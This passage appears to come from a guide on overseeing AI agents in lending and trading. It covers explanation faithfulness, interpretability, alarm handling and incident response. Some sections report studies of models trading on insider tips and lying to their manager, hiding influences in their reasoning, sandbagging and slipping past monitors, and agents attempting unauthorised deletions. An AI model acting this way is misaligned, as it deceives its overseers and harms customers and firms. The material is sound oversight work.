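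The sentence about the head office is a control, because any edit may disturb a model. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between short profiles of films or people and state what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. He then added either the missing fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length to that profile. In one set of 387 cases, the odds of the choice moving to the edited candidate were 3.57 times higher with the missing fact, but the uncertainty was wide (1.54 to 8.26) and the effect was not confirmed in a second group of models. In another set, an irrelevant sentence had more effect on a candidate the model had named than on one it had not mentioned. Without the irrelevant sentences, some of this disturbance would have looked like evidence that the stated reasons were true.

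Rastogi also found that about 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. Staff should therefore check a stated reason against the file before doing any reruns.

### True reasons that are incomplete

A stated reason can be true and still mislead the borrower. Suppose the lender corrects the leverage ratio to 4.0 times and refuses the loan. Its policy also requires EBITDA of at least four times yearly interest. The company has EBITDA of $120m and interest of $38m, a ratio of only 3.2, so it breaks both rules. A refusal letter that mentions only leverage would be accurate, but the company could fix its leverage and be refused again. Repaying $60m of debt would bring leverage down to 3.5 times, but if interest fell in proportion, EBITDA would still be only 3.6 times interest.

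*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) measures how often this happens. It uses 141,750 explanations from 20 language models for decisions under exact rules, such as eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited could reverse the refusal while the person's request stayed the same.

When a refusal had several reasons, 37% of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason still failed. Asking whether the reasons were correct found these failures no better than guessing, but asking a strong model whether acting on the explanation would work did find them. Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic passed in 92% to 99% of these cases, but most of the stronger models fell below 80% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons. A lender with written rules can avoid the problem by using ordinary code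 to list every rule the borrower breaks.

Changing a fact to see whether it affected a decision is also harder to interpret when several reasons were each enough to produce that decision. If either of two ratios is enough for a refusal and staff correct only the company's leverage, the refusal stands, and they might wrongly conclude that leverage played no part. Staff have to change both ratios together as well as one at a time.

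### Influences that models do not mention

In 2025, Anthropic tested how often a model's reasoning text leaves out an influence that the researchers had planted. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* describes the experiment, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises and extends it. The researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning text mentioned the hint.

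Some of the six kinds of hint were harmless, such as an answer suggested by the user or a visual pattern in the examples. Others were information the model should not have used, such as a leaked answer. The disclosure rate counts only answers that the hint changed. If a hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 50 of them, the rate is 25%.

That was the actual rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while DeepSeek-R1 reached 39%. Reasoning texts that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that disclosed it, so a longer text isn't a sign of honesty. Training the models to get more answers right improved disclosure modestly at first, then stopped helping. When training taught a model to exploit hints for a higher score, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. A lender that tunes its agent on accepted recommendations could likewise teach it a shortcut that never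 appears in its reasoning.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose numerical settings anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training method predicted its disclosure rate better than its size did.

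Hints that appealed to consistency had the lowest disclosure rate, at 35.5%. The equivalent in lending might be an old memo in the file that recommends approval. Staff can remove the memo and see whether the agent's recommendation changes, then check whether its reasoning mentioned the memo.

A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers, so a lender that stores only the finished memo loses much of the evidence. These rates depend on how researchers count. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

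Planted hints are artificial, and models may behave differently without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions instead. For example, a tester could ask whether company A has higher leverage than company B, then whether B has higher leverage than A. A model that answers yes both times, with a different argument each time, has given at least one false reason. The paper found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

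### Tests on financial decisions

A lender can't plant a hint for every possible influence, and it may not know what to look for. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated method for finding influences that a language model's reasoning doesn't mention. In one task, a model approves or rejects 2,500 synthetic loan applications. The method generates a list of factors that might matter and compares the model's decisions on versions of an application that differ in one of them. It reports a factor as an unmentioned bias if the factor changes decisions more than chance would and the model's reasoning usually doesn't mention it. Because the method tests many factors, it applies a stricter statistical threshold to each, which reduces false alarms but can cause it to miss small effects.

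*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) applies similar checks to alerts about possible money laundering. The system has to state what change in the facts would reverse its decision. A version that only retrieved supporting documents scored 0.41 on whether the stated change did reverse the decision, and a version that also checked those claims scored 0.58. The researchers also tested whether the explanation changed accordingly when they removed an important piece of evidence. Checking raised that score from 0.57 to 0.76. A score of 0.58 on the first test still means that many explanations would point an investigator to the wrong fact.

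There is a good case that imperfect explanations contain real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models on seven data sets, including one about people's incomes and one about a bank's marketing campaigns. Other language models guessed how each would respond to a slightly different case, first without its explanation and then with it. The measure is:

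gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 33%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some usable information about its own behaviour, and that its explanations are more than generic text about the subject.

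However, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every observer into a wrong prediction. The rate was highest for very small models and about 6% to 9% for the larger commercial ones. In the income task, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead when the cases differed in education level, but differences in sex or race had no such effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the problem is mostly that models describe poorly how they use the most relevant facts, rather than that they conceal a bias. For a lender, explanations of how a model used earnings and debt are therefore among those that most need checking.

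### A simulated trader that hid its reason

A model can also give a false explanation to conceal why it acted. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) gave an early demonstration in finance. GPT-4 acted as a stock trader in a simulated company whose management was pressing for better results. A colleague passed on confidential news of a merger. Although GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, it traded on the news and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade.

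*When Agents Collude* (2026) uses the same simulated company with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. In a printed example, the model recommends in its private reasoning buying before the news breaks and keeping the tip out of the report for "plausible deniability". In the report, it then attributes the trade to further analysis. When the manager asks the model whether it knew about the merger beforehand, it replies that it was lucky.

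One example doesn't show how often this happens, and a small model from 2024 is a poor guide to the most capable ones. The evidence on those models comes largely from their developers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take misaligned actions such as unauthorised transactions in realistic tests of computer work. That is encouraging, but the tests are OpenAI's own and do not repeat the insider-trading experiment.

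In the Llama example, the false report would have passed any check of its style or arithmetic. The agent's private reasoning exposed it immediately, and the trace would have too, because it contains the confidential message and shows that the agent read the message before placing the order.

### Reading reasoning text as a partial safeguard

Reasoning text can help catch errors without being completely faithful, as long as it mentions the problem often enough. To measure how often it does, the lender can collect files in which changing the adjusted EBITDA changes the agent's ratio, which proves that the agent used that figure. The lender can then count how many of the reasoning texts for those files contain the word "adjusted" or an equivalent.

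Suppose the answer is 60%, and 1% of correct runs also trigger the search by accident. If the agent makes the error in 10 of 200 memos, the search flags 6 of the wrong memos and about 2 of the right ones. A flag therefore raises the probability that a memo is wrong from 5% to about 75%. The 192 memos without a flag still include 4 wrong ones, so the absence of a flag only lowers that probability to about 2%.

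Searching a model's reasoning text requires almost no resources and works before any loan defaults. It also helps detect errors that have no simple check, such as a plan in the text to leave out an auditor's warning. Another reason to rely on it for difficult tasks is that a model that can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps has less opportunity to keep those steps out of the text.

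The safeguard can weaken from one model to the next. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that described reasoning text as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The technical report quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* defines monitorability as how much incriminating information the reasoning text contains about a model's misbehaviour.

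OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include such information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. A model can therefore misbehave less often while its misbehaviour becomes harder to detect.

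Model design may make a model's reasoning even harder to monitor. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more computation before writing a word. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can read their models' reasoning.

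If a lender measures a disclosure rate of 60%, that figure applies only to the model version tested. Staff need to measure it again after an update, even if the new version is more accurate. They should also avoid tuning the agent based on how good its reasoning looks. For example, penalising every mention of adjusted EBITDA could remove the term from the agent's reasoning without correcting the error in the ratio.

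### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Another approach, called mechanistic interpretability, is to examine the model's internal computation directly. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (Golgoon, Filom and Kannan, 2024) proposes using it in financial services. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), by Tatsat and Shater of the British bank Barclays, tries several of its methods on financial text.

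A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe, like the one that located faulty steps in agents' traces, is trained to detect a particular fact from these numbers. The lender could record the activations just before its agent writes an EBITDA figure, label each run by whether the figure was adjusted, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe works, the lender could use it to warn staff before the agent calculates the ratio.

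With 2,000 activations per word and only 500 labelled runs, a simple probe can usually separate the groups perfectly even if the labels are random, so the lender should judge it only by its accuracy on new runs. The probe may also learn to recognise something else, such as whether the file contains a results presentation. To rule that out, the lender should test it on files that all contain both EBITDA figures.

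A probe requires staff to know what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a long list of candidate concepts. It addresses the problem that a model stores many more concepts than it has activations, so that a single activation may respond to several unrelated topics. The method expands a list of activations x into a much longer list of features h, then reconstructs the original from them:

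h = ReLU(Wx + b)

x′ = Vh

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the values of W, b and V. It minimises:

‖x − x′‖² + α × (sum of all features in h)

The first part penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many active features, and α sets the balance between them. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) explains that the features are easier for people to inspect when only a few are active at a time.

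Tatsat and Shater used autoencoders trained on Gemma, a family of open Google models. One had 16,384 features, including number 471, which appeared to represent credit risk. The model itself generated that description, so it was a hypothesis that still needed testing.

The researchers also looked for features that responded to biased statements about loan applicants. These made up 41% of the active features for a sentence that called a single mother with irregular income a high risk, and 25% for one about income and debt. Of five such sentences, the system flagged three as biased and passed two. But the researchers wrote the examples themselves, and five are too few to estimate an error rate. And although the method detects biased language in a text, it doesn't show that the model would have made a different decision about a man.

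### From finding a concept to showing that it mattered

*Reading Is Not Using* (2026) shows why that distinction matters in financial research. In its experiment, a model read documents that did or did not mention a particular risk, while a sparse autoencoder tracked 24 features related to risk. When the model read about the risk, these features were about 60 times as active as in a neutral document if the documents were 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and about 30 times as active if they were much longer. When the model made its decision, the features' activity could not be used to tell the two kinds of document apart.

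The model's behaviour did respond to the risk at some document lengths, although the features showed no difference at those lengths either. The information may have reached the decision in a form that these 24 features did not capture. A measurement like this can therefore miss a concept that affects a decision, or detect one that doesn't.

To establish a cause, researchers have to intervene. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another and measure how much the output moves. Imagine two copies of the borrower's file that differ only in the label on the $160m. The agent uses the figure when the label is "EBITDA" and calculates $120m from the accounts when it is "adjusted EBITDA". A score that is positive when the model favours $160m and negative when it favours $120m is 2 for the first copy and −2 for the second. If copying one layer's activations from the first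 run into the second raises the score from −2 to 1, that layer restores:

(1 − (−2)) ÷ (2 − (−2)) = 75% of the difference

Tatsat and Shater patched an old OpenAI model, GPT-2 Small, as it completed simple sentences about finance, such as one about bond prices when interest rates rise. The model has 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and some of the heads in two of the later layers contributed most to the correct completions. This helps locate where a small model processes simple sentences about finance, but it is far from explaining a loan recommendation.

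Another intervention, steering, raises or lowers a feature while the model runs. When Tatsat and Shater raised the credit-risk feature, Gemma correctly rated 953 statements as "very positive" for a company's financial health, up from 654. This shows that the feature can influence the ratings, but not that the model relied on it in the original run. Raising an unrelated feature might also have helped.

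For the lending case, possible findings would support conclusions of different strength:

| Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe predicts which EBITDA figure the agent will use | The activations contain information about the choice |
| An "adjusted figure" feature is active as the model reads the presentation | The model may represent the distinction |
| Raising that feature changes the ratio | The feature can influence the result |
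| Switching it off changes 3.0 times to 4.0, and switching off unrelated features does not | The model relied on it in this run |

Many promising features fail at the later stages. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) cites research in which many autoencoder features performed poorly in causal tests, and therefore uses interventions. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) examines whether features that predict a wrong answer also help cause it. A feature that only predicts errors can still be used to flag them, but switching it off would not correct them.

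Interventions also have weaknesses. Changing activations can put the model in a state that no real document would produce, much as feature attribution can create data for borrowers who could not exist. If switching off a feature has no effect, another part of the model may have taken over its role.

### What a bank cannot do with a closed model

These methods need access to a model's internal numbers, and many financial firms build on models that a supplier runs on its own computers. A bank that can only send text to such a model and receive text back cannot:

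- read its activations, which rules out probes and sparse autoencoders
- replace or switch off internal activity to test what caused a decision
- read all the reasoning text if the supplier provides only a summary
- count on being able to reduce its randomness, a setting that Arunkumar V could not control for the commercial models he tested

The bank could study an open model instead. The study of financial markets that tested Mamba cites evidence that some autoencoder features carry over between types of model, so studying an open model may help the bank decide what to look for. But finding an "adjusted figure" feature in Gemma does not show that the supplier's closed model has one, much less that such a feature determined the content of a particular memo. The bank would still have to test for that in the supplier's model by changing the file.

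Testers can always change a fact in the prompt and check whether the model's recommendation changes, because this requires only the ability to send text. Mayne and colleagues tested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google this way. Such tests can show that a fact affects the recommendation, but not where in the model this happens or whether a different fact would trigger the same fault.

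Full access would not solve everything either. Tatsat and Shater say that tracing computations by hand is infeasible for large models and that the automated tools are still at an early stage. A bank could ask its supplier to run internal tests on the bank's own cases, but it would have to trust the results. To check the supplier's method, the bank can plant an influence in some of the files, such as a note from a sales manager who wants the loan approved. It would first confirm that removing the note changes the recommendation, then include those files among the cases it sends. If the supplier's report on them does not identify the note, the bank has little reason to rely on the supplier's findings about the other files.

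## Acting on an alarm

Monitoring, recalculation, trace checks and tests of a model's reasons can all raise false alarms. Someone has to decide how much to trust each alarm and what the system may do in the meantime.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a lender's systems produce 10,000 analyses, of which 50 are wrong, and a detector flags 90% of the wrong analyses and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong analyses | Correct analyses | Total |
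|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 498 | 543 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,452 | 9,457 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 543 alarms, or about 8%, are real. If e is the share of analyses that are wrong, d the share of wrong ones that the detector flags and f the share of correct ones that it flags, the probability that an alarm is real is:

d × e ÷ (d × e + f × (1 − e)) = 0.9 × 0.005 ÷ (0.9 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995) ≈ 0.083

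This detector classifies about 95% of analyses correctly, so a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.5% accurate, because only 0.5% of analyses contain errors.

When errors are rare, the false alarm rate matters more than the detection rate. If a detector found all 50 errors but also flagged 5% of the correct analyses, 9% of its alarms would be real. If it found 90% of the errors but flagged only 1% of the correct analyses, the share would rise to 31%. Running the detector only where errors are likely also helps. If all 50 errors are in the 1,000 files that contain both an adjusted and an unadjusted EBITDA, a detector that checks only those files, finds 90% of the errors and flags 5% of the correct analyses would raise 45 true alarms and about 48 false ones.

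The alarms are worth checking even though only 8% of them point to real errors. If checking one takes 20 minutes, all 543 take 181 hours, or about four hours for each real error. At $90 an hour, that is roughly $360 per error, far less than a mistaken approval that costs $400,000. However, a small team may not have 181 hours available.

### Ranking alarms and combining checks

Officers who can't check every alarm should start with those where an error would cost the most. Suppose 100 of the alarms concern large loans, on which an unnoticed error costs $400,000 on average, and the other 443 concern small loans, on which it costs $10,000. If 8% of alarms are real in both groups, the large loans account for 90% of the expected loss, and officers can check them in 33 hours.

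The loan amount should come from the loan system rather than the memo, where an error could make a large loan look small. A program can also calculate whether correcting the disputed figure would change the decision. If leverage is 2.4 times instead of 2.0 and the limit is 3.5, review of the file can wait. But the small loans contain about 37 of the 45 real errors, so officers should check a random sample of those loans. A fault that costs little on each small loan can affect hundreds of them, and it can also affect the next large loan.

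A second check can reduce the workload much further. Suppose it has the same detection and false alarm rates as the first.

| When an officer reviews the file | Errors flagged, out of 50 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first check flags it | 45 | 498 | 8% | 181 |
| Both flag it, independent checks | 41 | 25 | 62% | 22 |
| Both flag it, half of the false alarms shared | 41 | 249 | 14% | 96 |
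| Either flags it, independent checks | 50 | 970 | 5% | 340 |

Requiring both checks to agree removes most of the false alarms but misses about four more errors. As with two models, the gain depends on the two checks failing independently. Two programs that both mishandle restated accounts will raise many of the same false alarms, as in the third row. Recalculating EBITDA from the accounts and searching the agent's reasoning for the word "adjusted" are more likely to fail on different files.

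The lender could set the rule by loan size, sending a large loan to an officer if either check flags it and a small one only if both do.

### What a human reviewer adds

Sending an alarm to a credit officer helps only if the officer can recognise a real error. In the tests by He and colleagues, people found 44% of the reasoning errors in financial documents. An officer with that success rate would confirm about 20 of the 45 real alarms, so the detector and the officer together would catch 40% of all errors, although the detector alone flagged 90%. A credit officer would probably do better, because the alarm points to a particular figure, whereas the people in those tests had to search whole documents.

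The officer's incentives may be a bigger problem than their ability to judge alarms. An officer who dismisses every alarm unread is right 92% of the time, so a manager who counts correct decisions per hour will rate that officer highly.

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied how people use a model's advice on loans. Participants recruited online predicted how likely loan applicants were to default, and in a parallel experiment they made predictions about criminal defendants. The researchers varied how they presented the model's forecast, which affected the predictions and in some cases improved them. Under every condition, though, participants could not judge the model's accuracy or their own, and they did not adjust their reliance on the model to its performance. The participants were not professional loan officers,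 who know more about borrowers but may also have more files to review.

There is some evidence on how to reduce over-reliance, but it comes from outside finance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) studied 199 people who were given AI advice on choosing ingredients for meals. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance more than adding an explanation to the advice did. However, participants rated the most effective designs worst, so a firm that chooses its review software by user satisfaction may end up with less effective software.

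The lender can apply the idea of deciding first by having the officer work out EBITDA from the accounts and the policy, then enter the figure before opening the memo. In the lending case, the officer would enter $120m and then see that the memo shows $160m.

The Financial Stability Board's draft distinguishes meaningful oversight from nominal oversight. Meaningful oversight requires reviewers to have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. An officer lacks the ability without access to the accounts, and lacks the authority if the sales department can overrule the decision. If the lender pays a bonus for each completed file, officers have an incentive to approve. The board suggests rewarding the quality of review decisions, assigning monitoring to staff who did not develop the system, and investigating reviewers who always approve an agent's recommendations unchanged.

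A lender can test how carefully an officer reviews memos by planting errors. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because an officer who approves 98% of memos may be careless, or the agent may be right 98% of the time. If the lender adds 20 faulty memos about invented companies to an officer's queue and the officer stops 9 of them, the detection rate is 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 66%. Twenty cases are too few to compare two officers, but enough to show that many errors get through review. The planted files must not be able to trigger a real offer or payment.

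### Graded responses

Staff have several ways to limit the damage while they find out whether an alarm is real.

| Response | When it suits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one decision | One alarm about one figure | A delay, usually for a borrower whose analysis was right |
| Send the case, or all similar cases, to a person | The checks disagree or cannot settle the matter | Officers' time, and a result only as good as their review |
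| Lower the system's limits | Several alarms with no known cause | Some sound business, while errors below the new limits continue |
| Switch to a simpler model | A fault in one model, with a tested substitute ready | Less accurate forecasts, perhaps for months |
| Stop the system | Errors that spread faster than people can check them, or that nobody can undo | All the system's work, and the work of everything that uses its output |

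Holding a decision costs little, and for a loan it is nearly always the right first step. If an alarm has an 8% chance of being real and an error would cost $400,000, the expected loss from ignoring the alarm is $32,000. A day's delay rarely costs a lender that much.

A cluster of alarms calls for a broader response than a single alarm, because the next files may have the same fault. The lender in the monitoring example normally sees about one memo a week whose EBITDA matches an "adjusted" figure. By chance alone, it would see four or more in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. It could therefore decide in advance that after four matches in a week, every file with both figures will go to an officer until someone finds the reason. Only about 30 of its 200 files a month contain both, so the other 170 would go through as usual.

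When nobody knows the cause of an alarm, the lender can limit losses by lowering the maximum loan the agent handles, for example from $5m to $1m. Small borrowers would still receive faulty analyses, so this can only be a temporary measure. The Financial Stability Board's draft also discusses restricting a system to lower-risk work until concerns subside.

A simpler model is useful only if staff have kept it in working order. The old scorecard may need inputs that the lender no longer collects, or its most recent data may predate a rise in interest rates. Some lenders keep such a model ready by running it beside the main model as a challenger. In the lending case, replacing the default model would not help, because the scorecard would use the same wrong leverage ratio.

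The case for stopping the system is strongest when an agent acts in seconds, because an officer who needs 20 minutes per alarm can't keep up. But other people and systems may depend on the agent's work. If the lender's agent writes 200 memos a month and an officer needs a working day for each, replacing it takes about ten officers. A lender that has cut its team to three will leave most applicants waiting, and some of those companies may need the money to pay wages. Officers who haven't written a memo in two years will also be slower and make mistakes.

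In trading, halting an agent at the wrong moment can create a new risk. Suppose an agent buys $10m of one bank's shares and is about to short $10m of another's, so that a fall in bank shares would hurt the first position and help the second. If the firm halts the agent between the two orders, the firm holds $10m of bank shares with no offset. A safer halt blocks new positions but still lets people place trades that reduce the firm's exposure. In the Financial Stability Board's draft, the term "kill switch" covers everything from complete shutdown to a gradual handover from autonomous to human operation.

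The effect of a stop also depends on how the firm connected the system. At the bank whose agent proposes fraud-detection rules, staff could stop the agent and leave the approved rules running. If the agent itself screened the payments, stopping it would either let fraud through or block honest customers. Staff should work out what a stop would do to each system before they need one, and practise it.

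These responses happen only if somebody has the job of choosing one. On 19 October 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good and bad practice in firms' use of AI. The regulator found that some firms had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance, and that staff at those firms had no clear route for escalating risks, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

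### When an agent must ask first

Some actions should require human approval even when no alarm has gone off. An approval trigger is a condition, set in advance, under which an agent must get that approval before it acts.

| Trigger | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Any loan above $5m | Many small actions add up to a large one |
| Novelty | Leverage or an industry outside the range in the tests | A wrong figure makes an unusual borrower look ordinary |
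| Uncertainty | Repeated runs or separate sources disagree | The agent makes the same mistake every time |
| Reversibility | Releasing money, sending an offer, deleting a file | Nobody listed the action as irreversible |

A limit on each payment won't stop an agent from making twenty payments just below it, so the lender also needs a limit on the total per borrower and per day. Ramasamy, who responded to the Financial Stability Board's consultation as an individual, warned more generally that a series of low-risk components can produce a high-risk action, and proposed "action authority envelopes", technically enforced boundaries within which an agent may act alone. Any agents it starts would inherit its boundaries. Otherwise, an agent that can't release $6m could pass the task to a new agent that can.

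Lists of limits by amount usually give too little weight to whether an action can be reversed. A draft memo with a wrong ratio does almost no harm if someone corrects it, while a small deletion may destroy the only copy of a record. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the board's final report in which a large life insurer found in tests that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files, which no limit by value would have covered.

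Uncertainty is the weakest trigger if the firm relies on the agent's own report of it. In one example in the June draft, people intervene when an AI system's outputs have a low confidence score. Shankar, another individual respondent, objected that the draft lacked a test of whether oversight is independent of the system it oversees. The objection is strong for errors like the one in the lending case, because an agent that takes the adjusted figure in every run will be consistently confident and the trigger will never fire. A mismatch between the agent's EBITDA and a figure that ordinary code calculates from the accounts is a better signal, because the agent produces only one of the two figures.

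The June draft recommended human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's original scope. For transactions above a certain value, it suggested approval by one person or authorisation by two. CNA reports that the final guidance of 15 October 2026 goes further, calling more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and saying firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The change matters mostly because firms should now decide before an agent runs which actions need human approval, whereas the draft listed approval points as one of many possible steps.

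If too many memos trigger a review, reviewers won't have time to check each one carefully. An officer with 50 hours a month can spend an hour on each of 50 memos or 20 minutes on each of 150. The firm should set its limits with the reviewers' time in mind and periodically check how many approvals led to any change.

A trigger based on amount might well have sent the memo in the lending case to an officer, who would have read that leverage was 3.0 times. To support the officer's decision, the request for approval has to include both EBITDA figures and how much of the adjustments the officer would have to accept for the loan to meet the policy.

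### Knight Capital: 97 messages and 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a fault in an automated order router cost Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, more than $460 million. The router was conventional software, and engineers could read every line of it, but the failure was mostly in how the firm responded to the fault.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the firm installed new code on its router in stages in late July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person reviewed the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the code that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, so when the function was switched on,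 it kept sending orders to the market.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the loss by including them in its system monitoring. Their importance is easier to see in hindsight, because if staff received many such emails on ordinary days, 97 more would not have stood out. A firm therefore has to decide beforehand which messages count as alarms and who reads them.

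After the opening, the router took about 45 minutes to turn 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

Senior staff saw a large position building at the opening in an account with a $2 million limit. If the $6.65 billion of unwanted positions grew evenly and all passed through that account, it would have exceeded its limit within one second. Exceeding the limit did not stop the orders. The monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where a position came from.

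Knight had no procedure for halting a malfunctioning router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers as well. The rollback failed because the earlier version contained the fault, though going back to an earlier version is often sensible.

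A much simpler control would have worked without anyone diagnosing the fault. The SEC notes that Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. On average, each of the 212 orders led to nearly 19,000 trades. A program that blocked further orders once the router had bought or sold all the shares a customer wanted would have prevented almost all of the unwanted trades. A halt would have delayed some genuine orders, since the router handled 1% or more of trading in US-listed shares, but that delay would have been minor compared with the positions Knight acquired.

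Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, the SEC (2013) announced, without admitting or denying the findings.

### From alarm to cause

Once the system can do no more harm, staff can find out what happened. Suppose a credit officer has noticed that the memo in the lending case gives leverage of 3.0 times when it should give 4.0. Correcting the agent's instructions immediately would destroy the best evidence, so staff need to save that evidence first.

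The lender first preserves the borrower's documents, the memo, the trace and the version record. It also immediately asks the supplier to keep its logs, which the supplier may otherwise delete on a fixed schedule. Someone outside the team that built the agent should hold the copies.

Staff then replay the case ten times in a separate environment where the agent can't send offers or change the loan system. Suppose seven runs repeat the error and give 3.0 times. If all ten had given the correct 4.0, the original error might have been rare, or the supplier might have changed the model since. The frozen test set would help staff tell which.

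Next they replace one component at a time. Two things had changed in the weeks before the alarm (the details are invented). On 3 June, the lender gave the agent access to a database of company presentations, and on 1 July, the supplier updated the language model. Staff test all four combinations, assuming that the supplier still offers the old model:

| Wrong ratios in ten runs | Old model | New model |
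|---|---|---|
| Without presentations | 0 | 0 |
| With presentations | 1 | 7 |

If staff had only undone each change in turn, either reversal would have removed most of the errors, and two teams could have kept blaming each other. The full table shows that the agent makes this error only when it has the presentations, and makes it much more often with the new model. If the two models were equally prone to the error, a gap as large as the one between 1 and 7 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

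Neither change was a mistake in itself, which suggests the fault lay elsewhere. Staff add the policy's definition of EBITDA to the instructions, keep the new model and the presentations, and get ten correct runs. This supports the view that the instructions were too vague, but it doesn't yet prove that the fix works, because the true error rate on this file could still be as high as 26%. The new version has to pass the full launch test before it handles applications again.

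The lender can also use the table to decide how far back to look. A search starting from the model update on 1 July would miss the June errors, because the old model also sometimes used the adjusted figure. If about 30 files a month contain both figures and produce errors at the same rate as this one, the lender should expect around 3 wrong memos in June and 21 in each later month. To find them, it can use ordinary code to recalculate EBITDA for every memo since 3 June and list those where the memo's figure differs without a recorded approval.

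That list should include refusals. Companies sometimes adjust EBITDA downwards, such as to remove the profit from a one-off sale. Suppose another borrower has debt of $480m, EBITDA of $140m under the policy and adjusted EBITDA of $130m. Its leverage under the policy is 3.4 times, but the agent would use adjusted EBITDA, report 3.7 and recommend refusal. The borrower is unlikely to hear about the error unless the lender reopens the file.

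How the lender corrects an approval depends on how far the loan has progressed. If the lender has not yet committed, an officer can review the adjustments and refuse the loan if they are unacceptable. Once the lender has paid out the money, it usually can't demand it back just because its own analysis was wrong. It can record the true risk, set aside more for losses and watch the borrower more closely. On a $50m loan, the difference between an expected loss of 0.8% and one of 2% is $600,000 a year. The lender also has to correct any later work that relied on the memo, such as reports on its total risk, and remove the memo from any past recommendations it uses to tune the agent.

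Someone other than the agent's developers should decide whom to tell about an alarm, and the AXA Rosenberg case suggests that no senior official should make that decision alone.

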